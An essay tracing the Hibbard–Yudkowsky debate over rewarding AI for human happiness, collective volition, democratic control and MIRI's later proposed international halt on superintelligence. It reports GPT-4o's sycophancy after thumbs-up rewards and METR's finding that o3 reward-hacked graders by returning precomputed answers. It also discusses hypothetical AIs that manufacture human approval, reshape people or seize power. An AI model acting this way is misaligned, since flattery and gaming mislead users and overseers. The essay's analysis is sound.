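On 5 June Hibbard complained that the chapter confused his idea with some failed army experiments, assumed a machine that couldn't make distinctions that any human would find trivial, and ignored the proposal that had replaced his old one.

The army experiments were a well-known story, which Yudkowsky later told in more detail in *Magical Categories* (2008). Researchers wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly labelled all of another 100 photographs. But in the Pentagon's tests the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

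Nobody seems to have found a first-hand report of this experiment. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that it might or might not be fact, and a note in the 2012 reprint of his chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2012), says it may be apocryphal. Colin Allen, whose commentary accompanies the reprint, remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier and thought repeating it hardly enlightened anyone. He also objected that Yudkowsky jumped straight to a superhuman AI without explaining how it would arise.

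The story is not evidence of how often networks fail in this way, but it illustrates a real mathematical problem. There are 16 possible black-and-white images of four pixels, and 65,536 ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. After an expert has labelled ten of the images, 64 of those divisions still fit every label, differing only on the six images the expert never saw. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, there are 2^65,536 possible images and vastly more ways to divide them. Which division a program learns always depends on how it generalises as well as on the labels.

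Hibbard said he had never proposed using networks like the army's. Yudkowsky answered that their problem was a general one with learning from labelled examples, and that Hibbard had not shown an algorithm that avoided it. He argued that a young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets a chance to teach it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, he argued, its makers' frowns are too few to matter.

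The newer proposal, from Hibbard's 2004 paper, used two layers of learning. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be reinforced when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. A second set would learn how to act, and would be reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognised. Hibbard thought intelligent machines would change the world so much that a fixed classifier would go out of date. He repudiated fixed classifiers on 7 June 2006, although he was still not sure that they would inevitably fail.

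This design is an improvement because people can correct the machine's idea of happiness as it learns, but Yudkowsky saw no important difference. He imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" in place of smiley faces. The design is also circular, because the machine decides who counts as human, and those it counts then tell it whether it is right. Billions of real people would reject the speakers at first, but if the machine ever began to count speakers as people, it would treat their chirps as human approval of the speakers.

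Hibbard also listed six conditions for a fair test of his idea. The machine must recognise people as accurately as humans do and keep relearning how. It must count the dead as maximally unhappy, combine people's happiness, for example by averaging, and give unhappiness extra weight. It must also understand what makes each person happy in the long term and how people affect one another.

Yudkowsky was too dismissive when he called this rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic, but most of the conditions do depend on the one about recognition. Suppose six billion people average 6 out of 10. The machine kills them all, scores them at zero from then on, and makes a quintillion mannequins that each score 10. If it counts mannequins as people, the average rises to about 9.99999994. Extra weight for unhappiness would have to be enormous to change the result.

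### Knowing and caring

Hibbard thought the smiley-face scenario contradicted itself. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he wrote that Yudkowsky had imagined an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face.

There is no contradiction if the part of the machine that awards the score is less intelligent than the rest. A clever student taking a multiple-choice test marked by a simple scanner knows the difference between understanding history and filling in the right boxes. The scanner can't detect that difference, so if she cares only about her mark, her knowledge will not make her study history. In his message of 12 June, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a smile, but he doubted that it would classify them as its designers wanted.

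Three days later Hibbard replied that people agree very widely about what counts as human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to share this consensus if its learning were reinforced by agreement with people. He was probably right that the machine would learn it. But a machine reinforced this way can get people's agreement either by understanding them or by influencing what they say, and it receives the same reinforcement either way.

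On 7 June Robin Lee Powell, another reader of SL4, suggested that Hibbard's machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that most people would not recognise this as long-term life satisfaction. He asked why the machine, which would understand people as well as Powell did, would do something Powell could see they wouldn't want. Powell replied that his motives differed from the machine's, since he cared about what people said they wanted and the machine cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard answered that the machine would count what people said as one way they expressed their emotions. This widens the measure, but the machine still has a reason to change what people say.

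*Magical Categories* separates the two questions more clearly than the emails did. In it, Yudkowsky supposed that Hibbard had taught an AI exactly which human expressions count as smiles. He thought that the AI, once powerful enough, would still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. Better recognition would not prevent this, because the AI would not be mistaking dolls for people.

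Hibbard discussed the problem again with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). Hibbard argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values. He compared this to language, where programs that learned from large amounts of real speech and writing worked better than the rules that generations of linguists had written. Muehlhauser agreed that a superintelligence could learn our values but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard admitted he had no proof of a solution. He was more worried about an AI that understood its rich and powerful owners perfectly and dominated everyone else for them.

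Muehlhauser's reply has held up, and so has the comparison with language, since today's systems learned from human writing both language and a good deal about what people value.

By then Hibbard was changing his mind about the design. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) reported an argument by the researcher Daniel Dewey that machines would alter their environments to satisfy their goals without doing what their designers intended. In September 2012 he applied a similar criticism to his own work, admitting in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) that an AI built on his earlier proposals would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He called this the "true error", maintained that the smiley-face claim was wrong, and said that his admission made that claim moot.

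| Hibbard's proposal | What the machine tries to increase | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 column and 2003 draft rule | Happiness, according to a trained classifier | It drugs people or makes mannequins |
| 2004 paper | Happiness, according to a classifier that keeps learning from human agreement | It manufactures the agreement |
| 2008 paper | The long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds | It changes people so that they are easy to satisfy |

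The error Hibbard admitted is very close to the objection about euphoride, which also involves altering people until the machine can satisfy them. Schoon, Yudkowsky and Powell had all raised that objection years earlier, and Hibbard had answered each time that a machine that looked far enough ahead would not make this mistake. He never conceded that it would confuse people with dolls, and he had a good case on that point. In his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argues that an AI will lie to people or manipulate them only if doing so increases the value it maximises.

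### Machines that please their graders

Modern systems provide some evidence about both questions. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting the flattery. The usual tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

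A thumbs-up resembles the smile in Hibbard's rule, because both are signs of approval that a machine can learn to produce without helping anyone. The episode supports Yudkowsky's warning that a machine that does this can pass its tests. But it does not test Hibbard's full proposal, which gave heavy weight to long-term happiness, whereas a rating records how someone feels about an answer at the time. The episode also fits Hibbard's political argument, since a private company chose the reward and decided when to release the result. People noticed the problem within days and could still reverse it, which Yudkowsky did not expect to be possible with a superintelligence.

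The research group METR found a clearer case of AI systems knowing what people want without caring about it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 and other models cheated on programming tasks. When asked to make a program faster, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer the grading software had already computed and returned it. According to METR, the models understood what their users wanted and disavowed such cheating when asked about it.

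These models plainly have the understanding that Hibbard expected, but they cheated anyway, which gives some support to Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. However, the same systems do many tasks honestly, so training on an imperfect measure does not always produce a machine that cares only about the measure. These cases also do not show whether a far more powerful system would behave the same way, or would hide its intentions until it could win.

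### The clause and the rest of the rule

If Yudkowsky was right about happiness, Hibbard's happiness requirement had to be removed, but much of the draft could remain. The limit on computing speed, the licences, the inspectors inside design teams and the exemptions for harmless programs do not depend on what a machine values. A legislature could have deleted the requirement and prohibited learning machines above the limit until their designers showed that the machines were safe. Hibbard had already put the burden of proof on designers, but they would then have had to prove that a machine was safe, rather than that it met a definition. Nobody knew how to do that in 2003, so the amended rule would in practice have banned learning machines above the limit.

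The objection defeats laws that name one measurable value and treat any machine with that value as safe. It also counts against Hibbard's 2004 view that the details of reinforcement values are political issues for an educated public to settle. Voters can reasonably decide whether to give priority to the unhappiest people, but their approval doesn't make a classifier safe.

Yudkowsky claimed more broadly that legislators would choose a fatal rule, but one amateur draft is weak evidence for that. A future legislature might still prescribe a value, and Hibbard took nine years to acknowledge his error, which suggests how long a bad clause could go uncorrected.

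Private designers make the same kind of mistake. In 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* as a design for a safe AI. In June 2006 he wrote that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a piece of standard mathematics. No inspector would have had the authority to stop someone from building the AI it described.

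## Who may decide for everyone

Hibbard ended his draft regulation of May 2003 with a section headed "The consent of the governed". He wrote that the singularity would be much better if the public understood it and controlled it through elected governments. He argued that it is human nature to resist changes that others force on us. He also thought that anyone who respects humanity enough to want a safe singularity should respect people enough to seek their consent. He held this view whether or not his rule about happiness would work.

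The argument about resistance no longer holds if the AI is too powerful to resist, but the argument about respect still does. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her even if the operation succeeds. Similarly, a team that transformed the world without asking anyone would wrong people even if those people later liked the result.

In 2005 Hibbard connected consent with equality, writing that the social contract had gradually moved towards equality and that intelligent machines could reverse this by ending the roughly equal distribution of intelligence. Votes matter partly because no citizen can outwit all the others combined. The page for his research project at SSEC, the centre in Madison where he worked, states that humanity must exercise "collective, democratic control over this technology".

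### "No divine right of democracy"

Yudkowsky wrote in his reply to the draft that "there is no divine right of democracy" and that winning an election gives people the illusion that they are infallible. He thought that politicians full of "the holy indignation of the voters" would not have enough humility to survive the singularity.

His view follows from his belief that the main danger was error, not malice. A vote can settle whose interests should win when a factory wants to save money by polluting a river, but it can't make a bridge stronger when an engineer has misjudged how much weight it can carry.

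Defenders of democracy more often argue that voters can remove a bad government and repeal a bad law than that voters are infallible. Yudkowsky's objection is strong because an unfriendly superintelligence would leave voters no chance to correct their mistake. But a private team could not correct its mistake either, so the objection favours the Institute over Congress only if the Institute understood the problem much better, as Yudkowsky believed it did.

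Yudkowsky also doubted that the voters of 2003 should permanently settle a machine's morals. In his reply of 10 May, he wrote that neither women nor black people could vote in the United States at the start of the twentieth century. He exaggerated a little, since women could vote in a few western states and many black men could vote in the North. He expected later generations to find us barbaric too. He thought it no fairer for one civilisation to determine the next billion years than for one person to do it. This is a good argument against writing present-day moral rules into a machine, but it has less force against Hibbard, who expected his machine's values to change as people's did.

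Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and wrote that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute. In a closing note to the web version of his critique, he accused the Institute of "contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public". He wrote that its attitude reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. In his view, movements that claim to serve humanity but despise ordinary people always cause misery once they get power.

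As evidence he linked to two messages, one by Yudkowsky and one by the software developer Samantha Atkins. His website reproduces only excerpts. On 21 May Atkins had written that most Americans believe in demons, can't find Iraq or Brazil on a map and barely understand simple algebra. She added, "Your faith in them is touching". Most people would call this contempt, but it is weak evidence about the Institute, whose secrecy Atkins had attacked in 2000.

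If her complaints are true, most voters could not review an AI design, but Hibbard had left that to inspectors. People who are bad at algebra can still object to someone risking their lives. Yudkowsky himself gave a good example the following year in Fred, an imagined hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and may not know what a paperclip is. Fred still would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

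In the excerpt, Yudkowsky writes about Congress and about people who feel that an election has authorised them. He doesn't call ordinary people stupid. He also gave programmers no special standing, calling them only "sample instances of humans" in his 2002 argument with Leitl. Hibbard was therefore right that Yudkowsky had a low opinion of the democratic process, at least for this purpose, but had weaker grounds for accusing him of contempt for the public.

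### How collective volition was meant to work

Instead of a vote, Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would represent the whole species. He described it in a 2004 essay that he first called *Collective Volition* and later *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). The later edition starts with an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky said that Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

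The AI would do something similar for everyone alive. It would model each person's mind in as much detail as it needed and estimate what that person would want after four changes:

- She knows more.
- She thinks faster, or better.
- She is more the person she wishes she were. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred but sincerely hopes to stop hating people, his volition does not include the murder.
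- She has "grown up farther together" with other people, so the AI also has to estimate how they would influence one another.

The AI would then look for wishes on which people agreed. It would give less weight to a wish that was hard to predict, that contradicted itself, or that the person's present self could not understand. Yudkowsky wrote that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this would not be a majority vote. He gave no formula, but if 60 people wanted a change with a strength of 1 and 10 opposed it with a strength of 8, the opposition would outweigh the support by 80 to 60.

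Preventing something would also take less agreement than making it happen. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping them from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Yudkowsky revised the plan within two days of writing it. He now thought that rules like these might belong to a system that humanity chose later, and that the AI's first job was to find out what system people would want. The answer might be a constitution, a legislative procedure, a different AI or no AI at all. If people's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI was supposed to stop safely instead of guessing. Democracy could come after the singularity, with people's direct votes taking over once they were wise enough that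 their decisions matched their volitions.

On SL4 that June, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted the AI to treat its decisions as approximations of what humanity would decide if people knew more and thought better, though he was not sure how to define this formally. The AI would not treat humanity's wishes as a target to satisfy. An AI with that goal could alter people until their wishes were easy to satisfy, the flaw Hibbard found in his own designs in 2012.

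### "Who are you to decide?"

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He replied that he was more worried about well-intentioned university researchers, because they would also kill everyone and were much more likely to build one first. He also used the question to explain why he thought his design was fair.

Suppose the terrorists are unusually careful and afraid of ruining the future of Islam by mistake. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an, but they could advise him to trust what he would think if he knew more and had grown up further with the rest of humanity, and to include the whole world. They should then follow the same advice themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that he followed this advice.

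This is a good answer to "who are you to decide?" because it limits a builder to a rule that he would want his worst enemy to use in his place. But it is persuasive only to people who already admit that they may be wrong. Someone certain of a scripture or a political theory may see no reason to count unbelievers' wishes. Yudkowsky also admitted that he didn't know whether two equally careful teams would agree on how to start the process.

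The essay also answers readers' questions, including one from Samantha Atkins, who asked whether the best volition might belong to a rare individual or a small group. Yudkowsky strongly disliked giving more weight to the wise and kind, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He argued that if our best people are not good enough, the AI should extrapolate them further, and then it might as well extrapolate everyone. On this point he was more democratic than Atkins, although Hibbard had linked their messages as evidence of the same contempt.

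Another reader, Christian Rovner, worried about minorities. Yudkowsky agreed that if 80% of extrapolated humanity were selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to write a bill of rights into the AI. He expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also thought that fixing the outcome in advance would amount to taking over the world, because the programmers would then have "the power of determination" instead of humanity.

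Yudkowsky did allow the programmers to stop the AI, but not to steer it towards an outcome they preferred. They could switch it off at any time before the final launch, or appoint a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the first version failed, he would let them try perhaps two others. He calculated that choosing among three versions would give them about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Choosing among 16 would give them 4 bits, and he thought they should be extremely reluctant to do that.

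This calculation leaves out most of the programmers' influence. Before the first attempt, they have to decide whose minds count, what it means to have grown up further together, and who should be the Last Judge. Yudkowsky acknowledged that such choices could make a huge difference and that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He could promise only that the programmers would not deliberately use that influence for themselves.

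The plan also did not include asking living people for permission. In *Update to Friendly AI theory*, Yudkowsky (2004) announced that if he heard no objections before the singularity, he would assume the whole species was "okay with this". He was joking, but the AI was supposed to work out what people would say instead of asking them. He also discouraged the enthusiasts on SL4 from speculating about what humanity's volition would choose, because he thought it distracted them from technical work. Anyone who wanted to speculate had to donate to the Institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a free pass until the singularity, though pointing out problems remained free. Hibbard, by contrast, wanted the whole public to discuss what sort of future it preferred.

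### Hibbard's reply of December 2005

In his second critique, Hibbard complained that collective volition still ignored politics before the singularity. By his reading, the essay's advice to avoid political fights over AI meant that the only path to safety was for the Institute to build its AI before anyone else. He thought the Institute would probably lose that race.

Hibbard also asked what would happen if the AI could not find a collective volition and shut itself down as planned. Nothing would then stop another group from building a superintelligence by some other method. If the Institute's followers then turned to politics to prevent it, he expected them to lose, because voters would be getting enormous benefits from smarter machines.

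Yudkowsky had considered this kind of failure, but only from the Institute's side. His fallback was to extrapolate something else, such as an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. The programmers would then have to choose whom to imagine, which would give them more influence while weakening their claim to represent real people.

Hibbard thought the process was likely to fail, because a prediction gives a range of possible futures and one collective volition may not fit all of them. He added that the laws of physics were still unsettled, so he could hardly imagine the process converging on an answer, however powerful the AI was.

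The argument from physics is weak because we don't need a final theory of physics to predict that nearly everyone would want to survive. Yudkowsky had written that a rough estimate might be enough for emergencies. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something.

Moral disagreement is a greater problem, because it may remain after everyone knows the facts. Yudkowsky hoped that hateful wishes would cancel out and loving ones would add up, like the light waves in a laser. Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, he wrote, but Gandhi loves everyone. This works when two groups of similar size hate each other. If a large majority hates the same small minority, the majority's hateful wishes add up too. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page says that one of the plan's main problems is that human values may not converge.

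Hibbard's other objection was that the essay described a "final" state of the human future, while history suggests that further progress is always possible. He preferred a continuing interaction between people and the machine. He partly misread the essay, since Yudkowsky described collective volition as a beginning that he expected people to replace. But Hibbard was right that some very important decisions would be permanent. The launch itself would be irrevocable, and Yudkowsky guessed that the next system might include a bill of rights that people could never repeal.

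### The question of May 2006

Hibbard restated these objections as a dilemma in a question he submitted before the Stanford summit. Yudkowsky said that only a particular kind of design was safe, but he rejected government regulation to enforce it. Either governments would have to make everyone use that design, or the Institute would have to build its AI first and let it take over the world before governments could react.

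Yudkowsky does not appear to have answered in public, but his 2004 essay suggests part of an answer. It describes setting a superintelligence in motion before anyone else builds a careless one, so he did intend the Institute to be first. He would probably have denied that the Institute meant to take over the world. In the essay, programmers take over the world when they bend the outcome towards their own wishes, and he forbade them to do that. But Hibbard meant that a private group's machine would gain power over governments without their agreement, which could happen even if its programmers never gave it a selfish order.

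A third possibility was for the Institute to persuade every other capable project to adopt its ideas, as it had hoped to do since 2001. But any project could refuse, and by Yudkowsky's own account one careless project could kill everyone.

He might also have replied that the AI would interfere very little, since he guessed that humanity would want "emergency first aid" from it rather than a ruler. But the emergency that worried him most was somebody building an unfriendly AI. If the Pentagon were building one, the Institute's AI would have to overrule the American government. Hibbard's dilemma therefore remains, although the takeover might be much gentler than the phrase suggests.

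### What outsiders could check, and what they could refuse

Suppose a lottery official draws the winning number alone in a locked room. He may be honest, in which case everyone had an equal chance, but the losers have no good reason to believe him. Sensible organisers therefore hold the draw in public.

Collective volition has the same problem. Even if it were fair, nobody outside the project could verify that. A reader of the essay could not tell whether the programmers had tried three versions or sixteen, or whether the finished AI counted everyone. Yudkowsky's general safety rule was not to trust anything until you see that it works better than you do. He applied this rule to programmers checking an AI, but the public had at least as much reason to apply it to the programmers.

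Yudkowsky also saw the danger of telling people what they really want. He wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests, because humans are bad at guessing what others want and too fond of running other people's lives. He thought a properly built AI would not share these faults. But until the AI is running, only its programmers can assure Fred that it will follow his volition, and they are in the same position as the politician. Hibbard's comparison with Marxism also has some merit here, since Marxist parties often claimed to know the workers' real interests better than the workers did.

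Hibbard wrote in 2003 that he could hardly imagine "a safe singularity created in secret". He later proposed publishing the design, which would let outsiders check much of what the Institute promised.

Consent can't replace such checks. If 60% of people vote to switch on a machine that has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the vote doesn't reduce that chance. It also imposes the risk on the other 40% and on children too young to vote, whereas a patient who agrees to an operation risks only her own life.

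An elected government might also lose control of its own machine. The later essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the machine can defeat the army. Hibbard's choice between trusting representatives and trusting the Institute was therefore too simple, because trusting representatives also depends on whether they could still give the machine orders and whether voters could still remove them.

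A public vote is more useful for refusing a project than for approving one, because recognizing that nobody has shown a design to be safe takes much less knowledge than determining that it is safe. Yudkowsky similarly designed his first version of collective volition to be cautious about approving actions and sensitive to objections. Governments could have given living people the same kind of veto without choosing an AI's values. But a refusal in one country would have left less careful builders free to continue elsewhere, so the veto would have needed treaties like those Hibbard proposed.

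## How the Institute came to ask for government control

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, wanted to slow down AI research, and Hibbard told him that nobody could. They exchanged messages from April to July, starting from six statements they both accepted. For example, they agreed that machines with general intelligence would probably arrive within the century, that these machines could threaten humanity's existence, and that people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily. They also agreed that safety research should go faster, but Muehlhauser wanted work on more capable AI to go slower as well, so that safe machines would come first. Hibbard answered that businesses, investors, politicians, armies and doctors all had strong reasons to push AI forward, and that the effort was better spent on making AI safe.

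Muehlhauser thought slowing down was very difficult but "not impossible". He suggested persuading the few researchers who did the most promising work to stop, as Joseph Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. He also suggested getting governments to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but feared this might start an arms race.

Hibbard told Muehlhauser that the Institute would need politics whatever it wanted to achieve. Slowing AI worldwide would take an intense political effort, and if anyone discovered how to build a safe AI, somebody would have to make other designers use that knowledge. This was a friendlier form of the question he had put to Yudkowsky in 2006. Muehlhauser said he shared the concern but doubted that educating the public would help, since history suggested that the masses might not decide wisely, and experts might do no better.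 Hibbard cited the successes of the environmental, civil rights and arms control movements. Neither man mentioned the draft regulation of 2003 or asked whether the Institute should still build an AI itself.

By the end of the year, Hibbard had won an Institute prize for a paper on AI safety and become one of its research associates.

### The end of the plan to build Friendly AI

In 2000 the Institute announced that it "seriously intends to build a true general intelligence". Yudkowsky expected this to take five to twenty years, probably eight to ten, according to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* In 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concentrated on the mathematics of alignment, the later term for making an AI's goals match what people want.

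The plan to build an AI faded without a clear announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that in October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, still saw it as an open question whether MIRI should mainly think about building its own Friendly AI or publish research for everyone.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had argued against the plan since 2004, returned to it in late 2025 in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He treated it as MIRI's strategy in about 2013, but some readers disagreed. One had spent hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade and remembered them mainly trying to solve alignment, build a research field and help important people make better decisions. The reader accepted that the plan might have been more important during four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential.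 Another recalled that around 2016 MIRI switched from planning an AI that would act on humanity's extrapolated wishes to planning a limited one that would keep the world stable while people solved the remaining problems.

Dai's objections resemble Hibbard's. He thought a small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden danger, that success would give a few people the power to change the world, and that most of the world would not have trusted them with it. One reader agreed that the plan was very bad, but replied that its supporters had thought every other plan was worse. The reader argued that an international project would have much the same faults, and that if it waited for global consent, somebody else would build the AI. This is a good defence if, as Yudkowsky had believed in 2001, nobody can stop others from building it.

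MIRI gave up for technical reasons. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

### The call for a halt

In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in *TIME* magazine. He asked governments to shut down the large clusters of chips that train AI, track every such chip sold, and limit how much computing power anyone could use for training. The limit would fall as training methods improved. He wanted no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he thought the others should fear a war less than a breach of the ban, and should be willing to destroy the cluster with an airstrike.

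In 2001 he had argued that nobody could carry out such a ban. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the change in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He wrote that the difficulties of an international halt were so obvious that until recently MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution. It had since lost most of that hope, and the public response to its warnings had been better than it expected. The *TIME* essay was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and people outside the field had often reacted quite reasonably. At a Senate forum in November 2023, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

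In his *Written statement* (2023) to that forum, Bourgon still described MIRI as an organisation that studied the technical challenges of making AI safe. Within weeks it had made policy and public communication its priorities. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called for governments to stop the most advanced AI work "for a very long time", and a strategy paper the next month had the heading "Shut it Down". Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of.

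At least one staff member disagreed with the new priorities. In a note to the update, Lisa Thiergart wrote that MIRI was better at research than at campaigning and should work on the technical questions regulators faced, such as how to write safety standards that use measurements correctly. She did not expect substantial regulation within one to three years. California passed its frontier AI law in 2025, but it is far weaker than a halt.

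In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book became a bestseller. The following January Congressman Brad Sherman, who had raised the subject at the 2003 House hearing, held up the book in the chambers of Congress. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled the event in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

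MIRI was by then much larger than the organisation Hibbard had criticised. In 2004 the Institute had appealed for $10,000, while MIRI set out to raise $6 million by the end of 2025 (MIRI, 2025).

### The draft agreement

MIRI's governance researchers considered other kinds of government control before they drafted a treaty. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four futures, including one in which the American government runs its own project to build advanced AI, which is close to the stricter version of Hibbard's 2003 scheme. They found the risk unacceptable in every future except an international halt.

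In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains the full text of a proposed agreement for such a halt. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join.

The agreement would regulate AI training by the total number of operations used. Anyone could train an AI with up to 10^22 operations without permission. For a larger run, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal, with exceptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it in 2025.

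Governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. Each government would keep a register of these chips' locations and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any of them.

The authors chose 16 chips so that a hidden group would be too slow to do much harm. At half their top speed on low-precision numbers, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. But the authors expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to become quite difficult to find, and 100 chips could complete an illegal run in about four months. One such run would probably not be a disaster, because they set the limit below the level they considered dangerous. The margin would shrink if training methods improved, so the agreement would also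 restrict research.

The table compares the draft with the two earlier positions.

| | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Hibbard, 2003 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on computing | None, because nobody could enforce it for long | 10^15 operations a second for a learning machine | 10^24 operations for a training run |
| What the AI must value | No legal requirement | Human happiness | No legal requirement, but only approved training methods |
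| Who may build the most powerful AI | Any project, preferably a careful one | The government, and perhaps licensed teams | Nobody until the danger has passed |
| AI research | As fast as Friendliness allows | Free on machines below the limit | Illegal if it leads towards superintelligence |
| Countries that refuse | They make a ban useless | Treaties and inspections | Sanctions, and force as a last resort |

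One H100 chip performs 9.9×10^14 operations a second, almost exactly Hibbard's limit for a learning machine. The 2025 draft allows more hardware but prohibits projects that Hibbard would have licensed. Both plans rely on the fact that few companies make advanced chips. Like Hibbard, Scher and colleagues would like each chip to contain a device that controls its use, but they think a secure one would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need physical access to the chips.

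MIRI has therefore met much of the challenge that Yudkowsky gave Hibbard. An inspector can count chips and operations without understanding an AI's goals, and the draft gives exact numbers and deadlines. The part on research is much less precise. It covers methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and an international technical body would have to decide what "significantly" means. Hibbard had raised the same problem with the words "valid" and "good" in the Institute's guidelines. The technical body could revise the list of forbidden research as the science changed, which avoids the danger of fixing a theory in law but gives the body a great deal of discretion.

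### How close this is to relinquishment

In 2003 both sides called a ban on AI impossible, but MIRI's proposal is much closer to such a ban than to Hibbard's licences. It does not go quite as far as Bill Joy did, since people could keep using existing AI models and build specialised ones. The halt would end once researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Bourgon wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built a superintelligence. By contrast, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

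The closest precedent is Eugen Leitl's 2002 plan to ban self-improving AI until uploading was ready. Yudkowsky rejected that plan as unenforceable. By 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They wanted humanity to make some people more intelligent first, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to them. Like Leitl's plan, the 2025 draft provides for tracking hardware and researchers.

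### What changed MIRI's mind

MIRI had expected a small, very able team, possibly its own, to build AI first, but it changed its view. In 2026 Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame that training a leading AI takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) reports that he wanted the United States and China to treat these chips like the material for nuclear weapons, so that governments always know where the chips are.

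This also made monitoring look possible. Yudkowsky had dismissed controls on hardware because he expected that ordinary machines would soon be powerful enough. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement notes that Nvidia now designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only ASML produces. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. Hibbard had expected powerful AI to need conspicuous computers, and MIRI now agrees with him on this point.

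Meanwhile, alignment came to look much harder. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected Friendliness to be a small part of the programming. The 2025 draft allows for a halt lasting decades, because nobody knows how long the problem will take to solve.

MIRI also became more hopeful about the public. In 2003 Yudkowsky had little faith in Congress. By 2024 MIRI hoped that voters and politicians would understand enough to stop AI development, though stopping it requires less of them than choosing a safe design would.

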